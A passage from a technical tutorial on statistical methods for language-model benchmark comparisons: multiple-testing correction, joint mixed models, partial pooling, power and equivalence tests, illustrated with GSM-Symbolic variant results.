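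The correction makes real effects harder to detect. In the GSM-Symbolic results, if Phi-3.5-mini's true effect were as large as estimated, a new test with the same standard error would detect it about 77% of the time at the 0.05 level, but only about 37% of the time at 0.0025. With the correction, whether Phi-3.5-mini's result is significant also depends on how many other models were in the study. Twenty teams testing one model each would produce the same 20 p-values but would not correct them.

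The reply is that correction deals with selection. The evidence that Phi-3.5-mini's answers give about that model doesn't depend on whether anyone tests Gemma. But if a reader hears about a model only because its p-value was among the smallest of 20, the result is more likely to be due to luck. Holm's procedure also doesn't assume that chance explains every effect. According to the abstract of his paper, Holm proved that it protects against false positives "for any combination of true hypotheses", so some of the effects can be real.

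Rothman's objection has more force for variants like GSM-Symbolic's than for many other comparisons. These variants use larger numbers than the original questions, so it would be surprising if they had exactly zero effect on a small model's accuracy. Estimating the size of the drop is then more useful than testing whether there is one. But the reply applies whenever researchers pick out particular models and explain their behaviour.

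Correction can also favour the researchers' own conclusion. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have contrasting personalities, then tested whether this had changed the models' ability on three benchmarks. They wanted to find no difference, and applying Holm's procedure to the 24 tests made that result more likely by setting a stricter threshold for significance. They state that a non-significant result does not establish equivalence, and they also ran separate tests aimed only at detecting a loss of ability.

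Długosz and colleagues are in a similar position, because they argue that variant effects are less common than GSM-Symbolic claimed. Correction would have supported their argument by reducing the number of models with significant effects from eight to one. They emphasize the uncorrected count in the abstract and conclusion and give the corrected p-values in an appendix, because they are mainly interested in how particular models fail and less in conclusions about the whole family.

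That is a fair reason for following up eight models, but "8 of 20" is a claim about the whole family of tests. Relying on uncorrected p-values also leads them to explain effects that may not exist. They attribute the drops in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B to patterns learned from training data, because the other explanations they tested did not fit. The two models had uncorrected p-values of 0.024 and 0.042, and neither had a significant effect with any other prompt. The drops could also be due to chance, which Holm's procedure does not rule out for either model.

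### Matching the intervals to the corrected p-values

Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.79, which excludes 1, but a corrected p-value of 0.250. These results don't conflict, because only the p-value is corrected for testing many models. On average, one in 20 unadjusted 95% intervals misses the true value. Yu et al. and Liu et al. also report 95% intervals beside Holm-corrected p-values, and both state that the intervals are not adjusted.

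The simplest adjusted interval uses Bonferroni's threshold. For 20 models, each gets a 99.75% interval, which extends 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. With the Wald standard error of 0.41 from the first version of the re-analysis, Phi-3.5-mini's interval would run from about 0.10 to 1.14. Phi-2's bootstrap interval of 0.13 to 0.39 implies a standard error of about 0.28, so its adjusted interval would be about 0.10 to 0.54. These intervals match Bonferroni's procedure but not Holm's, so an interval can include 1 for a model whose result is significant under Holm's procedure. Researchers can report both adjusted and unadjusted intervals if they label them.

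### Too few resamples for a threshold of 0.0025

With 2,000 resamples, the template bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.002 if two estimates are on the far side of zero and 0.003 if three are, so Holm's first threshold of 0.0025 lies between these two p-values. If a model's true p-value were 0.0025, the number of estimates on the far side would average 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 across runs, and the result would be significant in about half of the runs.

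Phi-2's corrected p-value of less than 0.001 requires an uncorrected one below 0.00005. With only 2,000 resamples, its count must therefore have been zero, but a count of zero is also compatible with a true p-value as high as 0.003. The evidence for Phi-2 is still strong because its estimate is more than five standard errors from zero.

A p-value of exactly zero would also remain significant after correction in a family of any size, which can't be right. Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding one to both the count and the number of resamples. With the same adjustment, Phi-2's smallest possible p-value would be 2/2,001 ≈ 0.001, and its corrected p-value would be 0.02. With 2,000 resamples, no result could then be significant in a family of more than 50 tests, such as the combined family of 52 described above.

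Yu and colleagues used 10,000 resamples, so their smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, a tenth of their first threshold. Liu and colleagues used up to 99,999 random swaps between the two conditions they compared. They describe their smallest possible p-value, 0.00001, as a "resolution limit" rather than an exact estimate.

Estimating a p-value near 0.0025 to within about 10% takes about 80,000 resamples, enough to put roughly 100 estimates on the far side of zero. Researchers can run 2,000 resamples for every model and add more only for models near their thresholds. In the re-analysis, no model after Phi-2 was near its threshold. The closest, Phi-3.5-mini, had 13 estimates on the far side of zero, and its threshold allowed two.

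## Testing for an effect shared by many models

Długosz and colleagues tested 20 language models, and only Phi-2 had a significant variant effect after Holm's correction. Yet 19 of the 20 did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the average accuracy difference is −5.3 percentage points (calculated). Mistral-7B-v0.3 did better on the variants, by 2.5 points.

These results don't conflict. Holm's procedure identifies which individual language models have a drop in accuracy too large to attribute to chance, while a joint test combines the evidence from all the models to test whether they do worse on variants on average.

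### Twenty weak results

Suppose variants lowered every language model's accuracy by exactly 5.3 points. The published bootstrap p-values imply a standard error of about 3.4 points for a typical model, so a drop of 5.3 points would be only 1.6 standard errors. We can calculate how many of the 20 models should then pass each test, and compare that with the results:

| Result | Expected number | Actual number |
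|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy on variants | 19 | 19 |
| p-value below 0.05 | 7 | 8 |
| p-value below 0.0025 (Holm's first threshold) | 1 or 2 | 1 |

The drop can't be exactly the same for every model, because Phi-2's 20-point drop is far too large to fit that pattern. But the counts are what we would expect if variants were harder for nearly every model. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the variant effect is "strikingly less prevalent" than GSM-Symbolic implied. The number of significant models can't support that conclusion, because a test this weak would miss a real 5.3-point drop in about two models out of three.

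### Why counting models overstates the evidence

The sign test is a simple joint test that treats the direction of each language model's accuracy change as a coin toss. If variants had no effect, a drop and a gain would be equally likely, and the probability of at least 19 of 20 models moving in the same direction would be 0.00004. Another option is to count significant results. If variants affected none of the 20 models, the probability of eight or more p-values below 0.05 would be about 0.000003.

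Both calculations assume that the models are independent, but all 20 models answered the same 100 original questions. Although there are 2,000 answers, the chance variation from which questions were chosen is that of a sample of 100.

Suppose there is no variant effect and the chance errors in any two models' accuracy differences have a correlation of 0.5. Then the number of models whose accuracy drops is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 20. The probability that at least 19 of the 20 models change in the same direction is 4/21, or 0.19, and eight or more models have significant results about 2% of the time.

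A test of the average drop also depends on this correlation. The table uses a standard error of 3.4 points for each model:

| Correlation between models' chance errors | Standard error of the average difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | below 0.000000001 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.12 |

The average drop is significant at the 5% level if the correlation is below about 0.6. Długosz and colleagues don't report the correlation, but they could calculate it from the answers they already have.

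Many of the models are also related, which is another source of dependence. Nine are Gemma models, five are from Mistral, four are Phi models and two are Llama models. Seven base models appear beside their instruction-tuned versions, which started from the same training. The drops within these pairs aren't especially similar, differing by 4.7 points on average, compared with 4.0 points for any two of the same 14 models. Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points, for example, and its instruction-tuned version lost 8.2. Seven pairs are too few to rule out that related models tend to have similar drops, but the shared questions may be the bigger problem for this dataset.

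### The Wilcoxon tests

Ivanova and colleagues looked for a general drop in accuracy in the original GSM-Symbolic results. They considered it wrong to test all 25 models together because some are related, which makes the effective sample much smaller. Instead they built two sets of seven models from the latest instruction-tuned version in each model family, using the largest size for one set and the smallest for the other. This selection probably also excluded the copied rows in the published table, which appear to be for base models.

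The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks in each direction. A few small gains among many large drops therefore count for less than they would in a sign test. The test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest.

Seven models have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of gains and drops, so the test can produce only a small number of different p-values. The lowest is 2/128 ≈ 0.016, when all seven models move in the same direction. The p-value of 0.047 (6/128) occurs when one model moves against the others and its change is the second smallest in size. That model is probably Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose published accuracy rose by 0.6 points. If its accuracy had dropped like the others, the p-value would have been 0.016.

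Choosing less closely related models also doesn't remove the dependence caused by shared questions. If the chance errors had a correlation of 0.5 between models, accuracy would change in the same direction for all seven models 25% of the time even if the variant had no effect, compared with 1.6% if the errors were independent. The two sets also overlap, so they are not separate confirmations. Ivanova and colleagues call the evidence for a general drop weak, which is fair.

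The same approach can't work for the rerun if researchers choose one model from each series, because there are only four series. Even if all four models did worse on the variants, the two-sided p-value would be 2/16 = 0.125.

### One regression for all the models

A joint regression can use all the answers and allow for dependence between them. The first step is to put every model's answers in one table, with a column that names the model. For the rerun this gives 20 × 5,100 = 102,000 rows. The joint version adds three terms to the random-intercept equation for a single language model:

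log( pₘₜᵢ / (1 − pₘₜᵢ) ) = β₀ + aₘ + uₜ + wₘₜ + (β₁ + bₘ)xₜᵢ

Here m is the language model, and β₁ is the variant effect averaged over language models. Each random effect has its own standard deviation:

| Term | What its standard deviation measures |
|---|---|
| aₘ | How much language models differ in overall ability |
| uₜ | How much templates differ in difficulty for language models in general |
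| wₘₜ | How much a template's difficulty depends on which language model answers it |
| bₘ | How much the variant effect differs between language models |

The random effects for models and templates are *crossed*, because every model answers every template. The wₘₜ term, one value for each of the 2,000 combinations, is needed because one model's 51 answers to a template are more alike than answers from different models. In software shorthand, the equation is

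`Correct ~ Variant + (1 + Variant | Model) + (1 | Template) + (1 | Model:Template)`

This equation still treats the 20 models' answers to one original as 20 separate pieces of evidence about the variant effect, even if that original is unusually easy for all of them. Changing `(1 | Template)` to `(1 + Variant | Template)` accounts for this by adding a random slope for each template. Testing whether the slope is needed is possible with answers from 20 models, but not with answers from only one.

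*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, fitted crossed random intercepts for 12 models and for the items they judged. Items accounted for 6.6% of the variation and models for 2.6%, with the rest within each combination of model and item.

Researchers can use the joint regression for several tests:

- To test for an average effect, they compare β₁ with zero.
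- To test whether the effect differs between models, they fit the regression with and without bₘ.
- To test whether any model is affected, they compare the full regression with one that has neither β₁ nor bₘ.

The average effect across models can be near zero even when individual models change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested how language models judge moral dilemmas when the language of the story changes. In a mixed model, a Chinese story had almost no average effect, because some language models became more lenient and others harsher. The same could happen with benchmark variants if some models had memorised the originals while others did better on the variants' wording.

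The random effects have to match the design. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a single overall test for differences between several language models, with fixed effects for models and random effects for questions. It warns that the conclusions depend on specifying the random effects correctly, and uses its own first attempt as an example of an incorrect specification. A joint regression on GSM-Symbolic would also assume the same template variance for every model, which the separate fits make doubtful.

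### Partial pooling

A joint regression also changes the estimates for individual models. Separate tests use only a model's own answers, while a single overall estimate ignores the differences between models. *Partial pooling* is a compromise, which moves each estimate toward the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is:

pooled estimate = average + w × (own estimate − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

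Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across models, and s is the standard error of one model's estimate. If s is large compared with τ, w is close to 0 and that model's estimate moves most of the way to the average.

The published accuracy differences allow a rough calculation. Their variance across the 20 models is 22.6. Chance errors of 3.4 points would contribute 3.4² ≈ 11.6 if they were independent, leaving 11.0 for real differences between models. That gives τ ≈ 3.3 points and w ≈ 0.49, so every model's estimate moves about halfway to the average of −5.3:

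| Language model | Own accuracy difference (points) | Partly pooled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | −12.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | −6.4 |
| Gemma-7b | −0.3 | −2.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

Phi-2's gain of 2.5 points, the only gain among the 20 models, becomes a small drop because its standard error of 3.4 points makes it weak evidence against the pattern in the other 19. This adjustment is probably too large. The method assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, which makes such an outlier unlikely, but Phi-2's many empty answers are a reason to expect one.

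The estimate of τ also depends heavily on Phi-2. Without it, the variance of the remaining 19 differences is 10.8, slightly less than chance alone would produce, so the estimate of τ is zero and every model's pooled estimate is the new average of −4.5. But if half of the variance of the chance errors is shared between models, chance explains less of the spread, and the estimate of τ is 2.2 points without Phi-2 and 4.1 with it.

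Estimates of τ are uncertain because each model supplies only one effect. Even if we knew every model's true effect exactly, a 95% interval for τ from 20 models would run from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate. With five models it would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with four from about 0.6 to 3.7 times.

Related models reduce the effective number of models further. Enevoldsen and colleagues include a random effect for each model family, so that a family with many versions doesn't count as many independent observations. This is the right structure for a claim about language models in general, but the GSM-Symbolic rerun has only four families, too few to estimate well how much families differ.

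*DEPART* (2026) used partial pooling for a different reason, to avoid overfitting. It compared 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, which made hundreds of combinations. Instead of estimating a separate fixed effect for each combination, it used random effects, which pull the estimates for poorly measured combinations toward zero. It also gave each model its own random slope for the number of tokens the model needs for text in a given language.

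### Resampling templates for all models at once

Applying the template bootstrap to all the models together is simpler than fitting a joint regression. For each resample of 100 templates, researchers take all 20 models' answers to those templates, calculate each model's accuracy difference and average the 20 differences. The interval comes from the percentiles of these averages.

Each resample uses the same templates for all models, so an unusually easy original affects all of them together, as it did in the real experiment. The interval therefore allows for correlation between models without estimating it. Długosz and colleagues bootstrapped each model separately, so their results can't be combined in this way without the individual answers.

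An even simpler method is to average the 20 models' accuracy differences within each template and run an ordinary paired test on the 100 averages. The average drop would be significant if the standard deviation of these averages were below about 27 points.

Both versions estimate the average drop for these 20 models on new templates, not the drop for new models. Resampling models as well as templates is meant to cover new models, but it would treat related models as independent, and there are too few model families to resample families instead.

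### Five models and 200 problems

Leins and colleagues combined several of these statistical techniques to study ways of using more than one model call per question. For each benchmark, five language models attempted the same 200 items with each of four methods, giving 4,000 observations. The regression had random intercepts for the 200 items and for the 1,000 combinations of item and language model, and fixed effects for the language models.

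Likelihood-ratio tests showed an average effect of method on the programming benchmark (p = 0.0003) and on mathematics (p = 0.003), but not on chess puzzles (p = 0.23). Letting each method's effect differ between language models improved the fit on all three benchmarks, including chess (p = 0.002). On mathematics, having several copies of a model debate the answer raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points compared with a single call, but it raised Gemma 4's accuracy by 11 points and lowered GLM 4.7 Flash's by 9.5.

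The researchers also resampled whole items, keeping all the models' answers to an item together. On the programming benchmark, choosing the best of three attempts gained 4.2 points over a single call, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 6.5. The gains for the five models, however, were very uneven:

| Language model | Gain from choosing the best of three attempts (points) |
|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 Flash | +18.0 |
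| Gemma 4 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | +2.0 |
| GPT-OSS Puzzle | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −4.0 |

The published interval is for the average gain of these five models. If we treat them as a random sample of language models, a t-test on the five gains gives an interval from about −6 to 14 points, which includes zero (calculated). The average gain is therefore well established for these models, but a gain for a sixth model is not. Leins and colleagues reasonably conclude that people should test a method with the model they intend to use.

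### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has published *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a Bayesian framework and software package for this kind of analysis. In one of the paper's three examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated accuracy of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. The hierarchical model treats the two domains as draws from one distribution and estimates overall performance as midway between the two accuracies.

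Another example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on the reading test BoolQ and on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding questions, where its interval was 47% to 53% and Claude's was 34% to 40%. The equation has nested effects for model, domain and benchmark but none for individual questions, so it doesn't use the fact that both models answered the same questions.

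The largest example has 11,650 attempts by four language models at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. The regression includes an effect for each task and estimates how reasoning effort affects each model at each level of difficulty. More effort helped o3-mini at every level but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%, and a distribution that allows for this fitted the data better than the usual binomial one.

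In Luettgau and colleagues' approach, partial pooling protects against misleading results from multiple comparisons by shrinking extreme estimates. This protection depends on how well the regression estimates the differences between models. Unlike Holm's procedure, it doesn't guarantee a 5% limit on the chance of any false positive. Luettgau and colleagues say they need no correction because a single regression estimates all the parameters at once, but that can't be the whole reason. A regression with 20 separate fixed effects also estimates everything at once, and picking the most striking of the 20 would be just as misleading as with separate tests.

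The prior on the standard deviation between models can strongly affect the estimates. In the comparison of Claude and GPT-4o, about two-thirds of the prior probability is on standard deviations below 0.1 in log-odds. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.1 for the variant effect would move Phi-2's odds ratio from 0.23 to about 0.52, close to the 20 models' average of 0.57. Assuming 0.5 would move it only to about 0.29 (both calculated from the separate fits). Data from 20 models provide some information to correct a poor prior, but data from two provide almost none.

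In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This can happen simply because one model has little data and therefore a wide interval. Evidence for equivalence requires an interval for the difference between the models that excludes any gap large enough to matter.

### Named models or language models in general

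Separate tests with Holm's correction are suited to claims about individual models. A claim that Mathstral-7B relies on memorised questions needs evidence from that model, not just an average drop across 20 models. Partial pooling can improve the estimate for Mathstral-7B, but it assumes that the model resembles the others.

GSM-Symbolic made a claim about language models in general, which needs a joint test across models. Długosz and colleagues instead tested each model separately. Their tests can show that the evidence of an effect is weak for most individual models, but not that most models are unaffected. Based on the published figures, accuracy probably drops on average across the models, unless their chance errors are very highly correlated. Larger numbers in the variants could cause part of that drop, and a joint regression can include number size as a predictor, as separate regressions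 can.

It is harder to say how far the claim extends beyond the tested models. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each language model a random intercept, as if it were one human participant. But researchers choose models that are available and affordable, not a random sample from a population, and new models differ systematically from old ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing conclusions on the sample of independent items instead of the few models tested. *AMEL*'s author similarly declines to extrapolate to untested model families. The rerun covers open models with at most 27 billion parameters from four developers, so a joint test of its data would support a claim about small open models of 2023 and 2024.

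## What a small set of questions can show

Testing more language models on the same 100 original problems can't show how the drop in accuracy would change with other problems. The uncertainty about that change depends mostly on the number of templates, and it determines how large a drop must be for the benchmark to detect it and how to interpret a nonsignificant result.

### Originals and variants in the standard error

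Miller gives a formula for planning paired comparisons that separates differences between questions from chance in individual answers. For one language model's originals and variants, it becomes

SE² = (ω² + σ²/K₀ + σ²/K₁) / n

- n is the number of templates.
- ω² is the variance of the true gap between original and variants from template to template.
- σ² is the chance variance of a single item within a template.
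- K₀ and K₁ are the numbers of originals and variants per template, here 1 and 50.

In Miller's version, K is the number of repeated answers to one question. Variants can be treated like repeated answers if each original behaves like another variant of its template.

The spread of the 50 set scores gives the chance variance, as in the paired calculation for Phi-3.5-mini. In the rerun, Gemma-2-9b scored 61.1 ± 3.36 on the variant sets, so the originals contribute 3.36² ≈ 11.3 squared points to the variance and the variants contribute 11.3/50 ≈ 0.23. If ω² is zero, the standard error is √11.5 ≈ 3.4 points, and the originals account for 98% of the variance.

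The table shows what other designs would achieve for this model, and all its values are calculated. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size, here a true drop of 5 points tested at the 0.05 level.

| Templates | Variants per template | Answers needed | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 4.8 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,100 | 3.5 | 29% |
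| 100 | 50 | 5,100 | 3.4 | 31% |
| 100 | 500 | 50,100 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 400 | 10 | 4,400 | 1.8 | 81% |

Going from 50 to 500 variants takes 45,000 more answers and raises power by about half a percentage point. Similarly, in psychology experiments where many people respond to the same small set of words or pictures, adding people usually doesn't bring power close to 100%, because the results still depend on which words or pictures were chosen.

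*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit for benchmarks that use language models as judges. Some judges favour particular systems, and only adding more judges, not more questions, can reduce the error this causes.

Whether 50 variants per template is too many depends on how much a template costs relative to an answer. If a template costs *a* times as much as an answer, the most precise design for a given budget has about √*a* variants per template. That means 10 variants if a template costs as much as 100 answers, and 50 if it costs as much as 2,500. Fifty is defensible because a person has to write and check each template, while a small language model's answers cost almost nothing. The weakness of GSM-Symbolic is that it has only 100 templates.

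### Several answers to the same question

Asking an original question more than once also reduces σ²/K₀ if the model samples its output at random, but not if it uses greedy decoding.

In Miller's example, a language model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a benchmark's questions. The variance of a single score is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the language model's answers. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. In a comparison of two language models on 198 questions, under similar assumptions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

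Miller advises against trying to remove the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. In a true-or-false test at temperature zero, a language model always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. If the chances of success originally ranged evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the old total variance, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. Accuracy can also change. If the chances originally ranged evenly from one-third to 1, the average would rise from 67% to 75%.

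For GSM-Symbolic, the gain from repetition depends on why answers to the originals vary. Suppose half of Gemma-2-9b's variance of 11.3 came from random sampling and half from the particular names and numbers in each original. Asking every original many times would then lower the standard error from 3.4 to about 2.4 points, as much as doubling the number of templates would. Nobody can check that split with the existing data, because a single run isn't enough to measure random variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per question for this reason.

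### The smallest drop that 100 templates can detect

Gemma-2-9b's accuracy fell by 7.9 points, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.024. Under a normal approximation, that p-value corresponds to an estimate 2.26 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 7.9/2.26 ≈ 3.5 points, close to the 3.4 from the set scores.

An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 0.05 level. For the estimate to land beyond that point 80% of the time, the true drop must be another 0.84 standard errors away. The smallest drop with 80% power is therefore

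(1.96 + 0.84) × 3.5 ≈ 9.8 points

At Holm's first threshold for 20 models, 0.0025, the 1.96 becomes 3.02 and the detectable drop is about 13.5 points. The power for other drops is:

| True drop (points) | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11% | 1% |
| 5 | 30% | 6% |
| 7.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 10 | 82% | 43% |
| 15 | 99% | 90% |

Phi-2's drop of 20.3 points is the only one in the rerun above 9.8. The other seven significant drops were between 6.9 and 8.5 points, and the test misses real drops of that size roughly a third to a half of the time. The detectable drop varies by model, from about 7.6 points for Phi-3-medium to 11.4 for Gemma-7b-it.

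The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of templates. Reliably detecting a 5-point drop would take about 100 × (9.8/5)² ≈ 380 templates at the 0.05 level and about 730 at 0.0025. A 2-point drop would take about 2,400 templates at the 0.05 level, more than the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that stand in for survey respondents, reports similar limits for paired tests with 100 observations. The detectable effect is 0.28 standard deviations of the paired differences at the 0.05 level, and 0.48 after a Holm correction for the 666 pairwise comparisons among 37 models. The standard error of 3.5 points implies that Gemma-2-9b's template differences have a standard deviation of about 35 points, so the detectable effect at the 0.05 level is again 0.28 × 35 = 9.8 points.

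Some papers define the "minimum detectable difference" less strictly. *Ask Which, Not How Good* multiplies the standard error by 1.96 instead of 2.80. The result is the smallest observed difference that would be significant, and a test detects a true difference of that size only about half the time.

Small benchmarks have had this problem for years. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the improvement over the best existing system that researchers could reliably detect on several language benchmarks, and compared it with the improvements that papers had claimed:

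| Benchmark | Questions | Detectable improvement (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

On the three smaller benchmarks, the typical claimed difference was too small for the test to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they collected had enough statistical power.

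### "Not significant" is not "no effect"

Twelve of the 20 language models had no significant variant effect in the rerun. Nine of those 12 have confidence intervals that include an odds ratio of 0.5, which is the estimate for two of the models with significant effects. Even Gemma-7b, which lost only 0.3 points, has an interval that extends down to 0.53. These results don't rule out effects like those the study found in other models.

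*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how AI systems' stored memories drift when a different language model uses them, found a difference of 0.009 in one comparison on 172 cases. The smallest detectable difference was about 0.033. The paper concludes that its data fit a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

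The 0.033 is more reliable than the 10 to 15 because it needs only the standard error, while the 10 to 15 assumes that the observed difference is the true one. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from a study's own observed effect. An estimate with p = 0.05, for example, always has a calculated power of about 50%, so the calculation adds no information beyond the p-value.

*JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much rewording a prompt changes the verdicts of language models that act as judges, comes close to this mistake. It labels a result "underpowered" if the smallest detectable effect is larger than the observed one. At 80% power, that covers every estimate less than 2.8 standard errors from zero, including significant ones like Gemma-2-9b's. But it rightly warns that a small estimate from a weak test doesn't show that the effect is small. For example, an earlier version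 of the paper, with three judges from one company, reported no effect on judgments of factuality. With 24 judges, only four had estimates within the range that the researchers considered too small to matter.

### Equivalence tests

An *equivalence test* can provide evidence that an effect is negligible. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Suppose it is 5 points in either direction. The null hypothesis is now that the true difference is at least 5 points, and the researchers try to reject it:

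1. Test whether the true difference is above −5, with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.
2. Test whether it is below +5 in the same way.
3. Conclude that originals and variants are equivalent, within this margin, only if both tests are significant.

This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail.

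Gemma-7b's difference of −0.3 points has a standard error of about 3.5, so its 90% interval runs from −6.1 to 5.5. The model fails the equivalence test despite almost identical scores on the two sets. None of the 12 models with non-significant results would pass, even with the rather small standard errors estimated from the set scores.

With a standard error of 3.5, even an observed difference of exactly zero would not pass the test, because the interval would extend 5.8 points each way. If the true difference were zero, a study would need about 420 templates to pass the test 80% of the time, or about 2,600 with a margin of 2 points.

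Researchers who care only about drops in accuracy can run just the first of the two tests. Medical statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. With a 5-point margin, it needs about 300 templates if there is no true drop, but about 840 if the true drop is 2 points, because a 2-point drop is closer to the margin. In the rerun, Mistral-7B-v0.3 would pass because it did better on the variants, but none of the other 11 models would.

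The margin should follow from how people will use the result, and researchers should fix it before seeing the data. *JudgeSense* discloses that it set its margin of 0.02 after the first judge's results were available. A margin of 5 points may be sensible for a model with 50% accuracy but far too generous for one with 98%, because a 5-point drop would more than triple its errors. Researchers can instead set the margin as an odds ratio. Showing that several named models are all unaffected is harder, because every model's equivalence test must be significant.

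### Finding the power of a mixed model by simulation

The formulas above treat the accuracy difference as a simple average. A study that plans to use a mixed model and a template bootstrap should calculate the power of that exact analysis. Card and colleagues recommend simulation, which works for any test: generate artificial data with a known effect, run the planned test, repeat many times and count the significant results. For variants, the steps are:

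1. Choose the number of templates and variants, the accuracy on originals, the smallest drop worth detecting, the standard deviation σ of the template difficulties and the standard deviation of the variant effect.
2. Convert the accuracies into β₀ and β₁. For Gemma-2-9b, with 69% on originals and σ = 3.19, a 5-point drop corresponds to β₀ ≈ 1.7 and β₁ ≈ −0.48, an odds ratio of 0.62.
3. Draw a difficulty and a variant effect for each template, calculate the probability of a correct answer to each item, and draw the answers at random.
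4. Run the planned analysis on these answers, including any bootstrap and correction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction.

A power estimate near 80% from 1,000 simulation runs has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Bootstrapping each run with 2,000 resamples would take 2 million model fits per design. Researchers can instead compare designs with a paired test on the template differences, which takes seconds, and save the full analysis for the final candidates.

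Choosing the inputs for a power analysis is difficult. Card and colleagues use earlier results on similar data when available and moderate default values otherwise, and they advise calculating power for a range of assumptions. The published template variances are a reasonable source for σ. The existing data give little information about how much the variant effect differs between templates, so a study should calculate power for standard deviations of that effect from 0 to about 2 in log-odds. The accompanying repository, *NLP power analysis* (2020), has notebooks that researchers can adapt for comparing accuracies and fitting mixed models.

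### Significant results exaggerate weak effects

Significant estimates from a weak test are also distorted. With a standard error of 3.5 points, an observed drop must be at least 6.9 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true drop is 5 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is too large.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating the size of this problem both before and after collecting data. Their *Type M* (magnitude) error is the factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect on average, ignoring sign. Their *Type S* (sign) error is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. For a standard error of 3.5 points, the values are:

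| True drop (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (points) | Type M error | Type S error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 21% |
| 2 | 9% | 8.4 | 4.2 | 6% |
| 5 | 30% | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 82% | 11.1 | 1.1 | almost 0 |

The average significant estimate hardly changes when the true drop rises from 1 to 5 points, because it depends mostly on the significance threshold. In the rerun, the seven significant drops other than Phi-2's averaged 7.7 points, and the 12 non-significant differences averaged −2.7. Selecting by significance would produce a gap like this even if all 19 models had the same true drop, so the seven estimates are probably too large.

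*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* criticises Type M error for combining the effect of selecting significant results with the effect of ignoring the sign of estimates. Ignoring the sign makes noisy estimates look larger on average even without selection. At 10% power, the factor is about 3.5 for significant estimates, but it is 1.4 rather than 1 for all estimates. For a true drop of 2 points in the table, the factor for all estimates is 1.6, so selection explains only part of the 4.2 for significant estimates.

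Both errors also depend on the true effect, which nobody knows. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as writing that the calculations have mainly rhetorical value for designing studies and interpreting results, and notes that this seems inconsistent with the stronger recommendation in the 2014 paper. The calculation is most useful before a study, when it can show that a design is too weak to be worth running. Afterwards, an estimate that also uses data from other models, such as a partly pooled one, directly corrects some of the exaggeration.

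### Confidence intervals from 100 questions

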